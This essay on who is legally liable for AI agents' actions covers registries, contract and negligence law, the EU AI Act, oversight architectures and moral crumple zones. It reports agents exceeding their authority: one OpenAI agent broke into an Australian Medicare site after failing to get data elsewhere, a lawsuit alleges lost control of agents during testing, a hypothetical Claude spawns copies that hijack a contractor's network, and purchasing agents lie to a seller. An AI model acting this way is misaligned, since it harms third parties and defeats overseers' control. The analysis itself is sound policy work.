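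Raskar and colleagues call the index a "quilt". People can list their agents in it directly, and a company can list individual agents or provide only a link to its own registry. Accepting a link makes it easier for companies to join, but the index then holds less information about the agents they control most tightly, so an investigator would still need the company's help.

The design also lets a program look up an agent without the agent's owner learning who asked, by fetching a copy of the AgentFacts from a third party. This adds 30 to 60 milliseconds to the lookup, and Raskar and colleagues rated the method as only partly specified. To limit misuse of stolen credentials, they propose that credentials expire in less than five minutes and that programs check a list of withdrawn ones.

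NANDA would make it easier for the hotel in the stolen-card case to find the agent than to find its owner, who could have certified the agent herself with a cryptographic key, without giving her legal name. Websites can guard against this by accepting only certificates from issuers they trust, but those issuers then have to check people's identities, much as a central registry would.

Neither kind of registry can force criminals to list their agents. A website could refuse every agent that lacks verified details, but by Arkose's figures it would currently turn away nearly 98% of legitimate agent sessions. Until more agents carry such details, a hotel could let unidentified agents search for rooms and ask for a verified identity only when they try to pay.

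## Who is legally responsible for what a person's agents do

An AI agent cannot own money or appear in court, so when it causes a loss, a person or company has to bear that loss. The agent's owner is usually responsible for ordinary purchases, even if she was asleep when the agent made them. When an agent misleads or injures someone, the injured party often has to prove that a particular person was careless. Proving this gets harder as people run more agents and see less of what those agents do.

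### One night's orders

Suppose a shopkeeper who sells kitchen equipment has 500 purchasing agents and wants 25 espresso machines. Overnight, 40 of the agents each order 25 machines from a different supplier, at $10,000 an order, because none of them checks what the others have bought. One of the 40 also gets a discount by promising that the shopkeeper won't buy espresso machines from any other supplier that year. Another agent reserves some ovens by falsely telling the seller that a hotel chain has already agreed to buy them from her. The seller turns away another customer and loses $8,000 when the sale falls through.

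The suppliers and the oven seller have four main legal routes:

| Route | Who pays | What the injured party must prove | What changes if no person saw the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Owner | The order came from her agent and its terms were clear | Very little |
| Agency | Owner | The agent appeared to have her authority and made a wrongful false statement | Nobody can testify to what the agent "knew" |
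| Negligence | Owner | She failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | The evidence is in her settings, limits and logs |
| Product liability | Developer | A defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Technical evidence matters more, and some courts may presume a defect |

### Contracts that nobody read

The suppliers have the easiest claim. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets programs form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The shopkeeper therefore probably has 40 valid contracts, although she never intended to buy 1,000 machines. If she cancels 39 of them before anything ships, those suppliers can usually claim their lost profit instead of the full price. If the lost profit is $2,000 per order, their claims total $78,000.

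Her best defence is mistake. A court may release a buyer if the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was an error. But an order for 25 machines from a kitchen shop looks normal. The defence would be stronger if one supplier had received all 40 orders within a minute.

When both sides use software, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the trading program, and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance how an AI agent will respond to a particular offer, so a court might have to look at the owner's instructions instead.

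### Why software fits agency law imperfectly

If the shopkeeper had sent an employee to buy the ovens, the law of agency would decide whether the employee's acts bound her. An agent can have actual authority, which comes from the instructions of the principal (here, the shopkeeper), or apparent authority, which exists when the principal has given the seller good reason to believe the agent has authority. Even a careful principal is often liable for lies an agent tells with apparent authority.

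That rule would suit the oven seller, but an AI agent may not count as an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A malfunctioning program is treated like any other faulty equipment its owner might have. A court can still hold her to the orders on this view. It helps the seller less when the complaint is about a false statement, because the seller usually has to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was careless about the truth.

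*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that human agents must tell their principals important facts that they know or should know, but how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. The limits of an agent's authority can also be unclear. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use or which customers to target. A human agent must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes has to ask for clarification. The shopkeeper's agents also had to guess whether "the best price" allowed them to promise exclusivity.

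A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the seller herself, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the owner or the seller bears the loss.

Courts can sometimes decide a case without settling whether software is an agent. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The oven seller could likewise argue that the shopkeeper had not taken reasonable care.

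*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case along with *Mobley v Workday*. The plaintiff in *Mobley* claimed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as an employer's agent, and a US court allowed the claim to proceed. The alleged agent was the software company itself, which can consent, hold money and appear in court.

### What a careful owner would have done

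In a negligence claim, the shopkeeper might argue that she could not have foreseen a lie about a hotel chain. Blycha and colleagues answer that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. They think unpredictability is part of the risk an owner accepts and does not excuse her, because agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents.

It is harder to say what precautions she should have taken. US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose that on one night in 100, a false statement by one of the 500 agents costs someone $8,000, an average of $80 a night. Reviewing each agent's work for three minutes would take 25 hours a night and cost far more than $80. If each agent works for an hour, checking all of them with fixed rules and a small model would cost about $4 a night, which is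 worthwhile even if the checks prevent only a tenth of the harm, or $8 a night.

On these figures, failing to read the agents' messages was probably not negligent, but running them without a monitor may have been. Allowing the duplicate orders looks more like negligence, because a shared limit of 25 machines would have cost almost nothing. In practice, someone with hundreds of agents exercises reasonable care mostly by setting up safeguards before they start.

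The oven seller still has to prove what the shopkeeper set up. She or her agent company holds the instructions and logs, so he may need a court order to see them. If they no longer exist, he may be unable to show that better precautions would have prevented the lie. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, although they make an exception for some careless statements.

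### The developer's liability for a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. Blycha and colleagues note that courts assessing a defect also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

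None of this helps the oven seller much. The directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but it does not cover a business's lost sale. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss, and courts there disagree about whether software is a product. Product liability would matter much more if an agent had ordered the wrong gas fitting and a cook had been burned.

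A defect in a language model is hard to define. Many US courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. One bad order is not enough to show this, because a different model might have avoided that mistake and made others. The claimant might need tests of both models on thousands of similar orders.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public, but a ruling on strict liability for software could also help clarify the liability of agent developers.

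### When agents of different owners cause harm together

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with another company's models, a group of small open-source agents and a network-mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The main AI systems insist that they kept to the user's instructions. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

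A legal problem can remain even if better records show which agent did what and for whom. Suppose a website fails if it receives more than 50 requests a second, and ten owners' agents send it 100 a second, ten for each owner. Any one owner's requests would be harmless alone. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Here, each owner can truthfully say that it would, because the other nine owners' agents would still have sent 90 requests a second.

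US courts can still treat each act as a cause of the harm when several acts together were more than enough to produce it. The website's operator must also prove that each owner was careless. Sending ten requests a second is careless only if the owner should have expected many others to do the same, which would be easier to prove after a few well-known failures. If nobody was careless, the operator bears the loss.

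Contracts between the owners would not settle the operator's claim, because the operator is not a party to them. Blycha and colleagues point out that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has left open how contracts that divide risk in advance would interact with negligence and agency law when several AI agents are involved.

### How liability rules change what people do

Suppose the website's failure costs its operator $10,000 and the ten owners are equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, the operator can collect the full amount from any one of them, who can then seek repayment from the other nine for their shares. If each owner is liable only for their own share, the operator can collect $1,000 from each one it finds.

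The difference is large when most agents are anonymous. In Arkose Labs' data, only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions carried verified details. If each owner had a 2.3% chance of being traced, the operator would have a 21% chance of finding at least one of the ten. It would recover an average of about $2,100 under joint liability and $230 under proportional liability. Joint liability also gives owners a reason to deal only with agents whose owners they can identify. But it penalises the few owners who identify themselves, so it works badly unless identification is compulsory.

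Strict liability would make an owner pay whether or not she was careless. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 why this affects how much of an activity people do. Suppose each of the shopkeeper's agents earns her $30 a year and causes $50 of harm to others, even with reasonable precautions. Under negligence law she pays for none of that harm, so she keeps all 500 agents and gains $15,000 while other people lose $25,000. Under strict liability she would lose $20 on each agent, so she would switch them off.

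Compulsory insurance would help ensure victims get paid, and insurers could charge more for agents with wide permissions or poor monitoring. However, agents that run on the same model may all fail on the same day, which could leave an insurer with thousands of claims. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if owners had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

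Making developers liable has a different advantage, because a developer can correct a model's fault for all its users. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this is often more reliable than asking every business that builds on the model to add its own safeguards. But the developer did not choose to run 500 agents without a shared limit. If developers had to pay for every loss, they would probably raise prices or forbid risky uses, and owners would have less reason to be careful. One sensible compromise is to make the owner pay the injured party first and let the owner recover the money from the developer if a fault in the model caused the loss.

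Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold property and act only through a secure digital certificate, so every official act could be traced to its owners. Agents that need the company's money to reach their goals would have a reason to avoid actions that make it liable for damages. But the company might have too little money to cover those damages. If the shopkeeper's agents ran a company with $10,000, the suppliers would recover about 13 cents for each dollar of their $78,000. The law would therefore also have to require minimum funds or insurance.

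### California's lawsuit and the Medicare breach

The defendant in the most prominent case about agents both developed the models and used the agents, unlike an ordinary owner. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards.

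California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Its claims concern the company's own decisions and statements, so it does not have to prove what any agent intended. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

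California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as a violation, the penalties would total about $3.5 million. If it counted 80 incidents instead, they would total $400,000. Either sum is small for OpenAI, so the state's other demands probably matter more. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged violations.

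OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. Even if California wins, the case would do little to clarify a shopkeeper's liability, because she doesn't train models or remove their safeguards.

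The breach of an Australian Medicare website shows a more basic obstacle to holding anyone responsible. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next:

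| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after its arrival |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the weakness exists |
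| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The government heard nothing about the incident for 83 days, the last 29 of them after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

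An injured party cannot bring a claim until it knows about the harm. Here, the government learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. Someone with 500 agents may have no such records, or may see no advantage in searching them. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed time would help. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

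### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs, but its main rules on human oversight do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its abilities and limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations and professionals that use the system, to monitor it, suspend it if serious risks appear, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

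*Regulating AI Agents* identifies a gap between these articles. Providers must make oversight possible and can specify measures for deployers to take, but the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out complex ones. This is a serious omission because deployers are closest to what the agents do. The paper also criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time. That criticism may be slightly too strong, because the Act requires oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", which could include limits and human review only of exceptions.

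The Act may not apply to the shopkeeper's agents. Buying espresso machines is not a high-risk use, but using the same agents to screen job applicants would be. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions and contracts. A household with 500 agents would have no deployer duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

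Other problems grow with the number of agents and companies involved. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system, but this can be hard when an agent's model, tools and settings come from different companies. The Act mostly does not cover companies that supply only the tools. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, had about 125 staff in late 2025. People harmed by an agent can complain to a national authority, but the Act does not let them sue, so they must rely on other laws for that.

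### Why monitoring is not enough

Kolt, who also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, uses the economics of delegation to explain why more monitoring would not solve these problems. Employers delegate work partly because they lack the time or skill to do it themselves, and for the same reason they cannot easily judge whether it was done well. They can measure results, but goals that are hard to specify are also hard to measure. AI agents make this worse because they act fast and at scale, and make decisions that people cannot interpret. An owner who monitored everything would also lose most of the benefit of delegating.

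This is a good argument against relying on an owner's own observation, but a weaker one against automatic monitoring, which costs little and can work as fast as the agents. However, a monitor cannot determine what authority the shopkeeper meant to give, or who should pay when it misses something. Kolt suggests that agents should have a duty of loyalty to their principals and should ask when their instructions are unclear. But if 500 agents all ask, their owner's limited attention is still a problem.

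Blycha and colleagues propose writing the answers down in advance. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would work like this for the shopkeeper:

1. She registers each agent in an independent registry, which links it to her as the legally responsible person.
2. She signs a mandate, in both ordinary language and code, that states what the agent may do.
3. Before each action that the mandate covers, a separate program called a legal interlock checks it and allows it, denies it or passes it to her.
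4. A supplier's software checks the agent's authority before accepting an order.
5. If she withdraws the authority, any subagents lose theirs too.

The design could have stopped the duplicate orders only if the mandate sent every purchase to a central service that kept count. Forty separate interlocks, each checking only its own order against the limit of 25 machines, would have approved all 40 orders. The lie about the hotel chain is harder to catch, because the system would need another model to judge whether the statement was true.

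There is some demand for such a system. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customers have authorised. But Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge serious weaknesses. A badly drafted mandate could do more harm than no mandate. For most actions, the system detects a disagreement between two parties' interlocks only after the action has happened. People without a contract, such as the operator of an overloaded website, would still depend on ordinary negligence law. Unregistered agents can keep operating wherever others will deal with them. The claim that the design prevents certain failures has not been formally proved, and the results of a simulation comparing it with existing controls are not yet available.

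### The moral crumple zone

The architecture also records every approval under the name of the person who gave it. Blycha and colleagues accept that it cannot make that person think before approving, and they compare the person to someone who signs a document without reading it. The comparison is fair if the person could have reviewed the actions they approved. If each of the shopkeeper's 500 agents takes 100 actions an hour for eight hours overnight, she would have 400,000 actions to review, which would take about 111 hours at one second each.

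The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job in which people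 predictably stop paying attention.

The shopkeeper has less reason to complain. She chose to run 500 agents, kept the profits and could have set a limit. If she had told an assistant to supervise them overnight, the assistant could not have reduced their number or changed their permissions, and would have had a fraction of a second for each action. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, even when handling only one request at a time.

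In a civil case, the shopkeeper would usually have to pay for her assistant's negligence at work, so the assistant might never owe damages. The assistant could still lose the job or, as in Arizona, face criminal charges. The EU AI Act requires supervisors to have competence, training and authority, but it does not limit how many agents one person may supervise. A court could ask whether anyone could have supervised that many agents properly. If not, the employer was negligent in assigning the job and is responsible.
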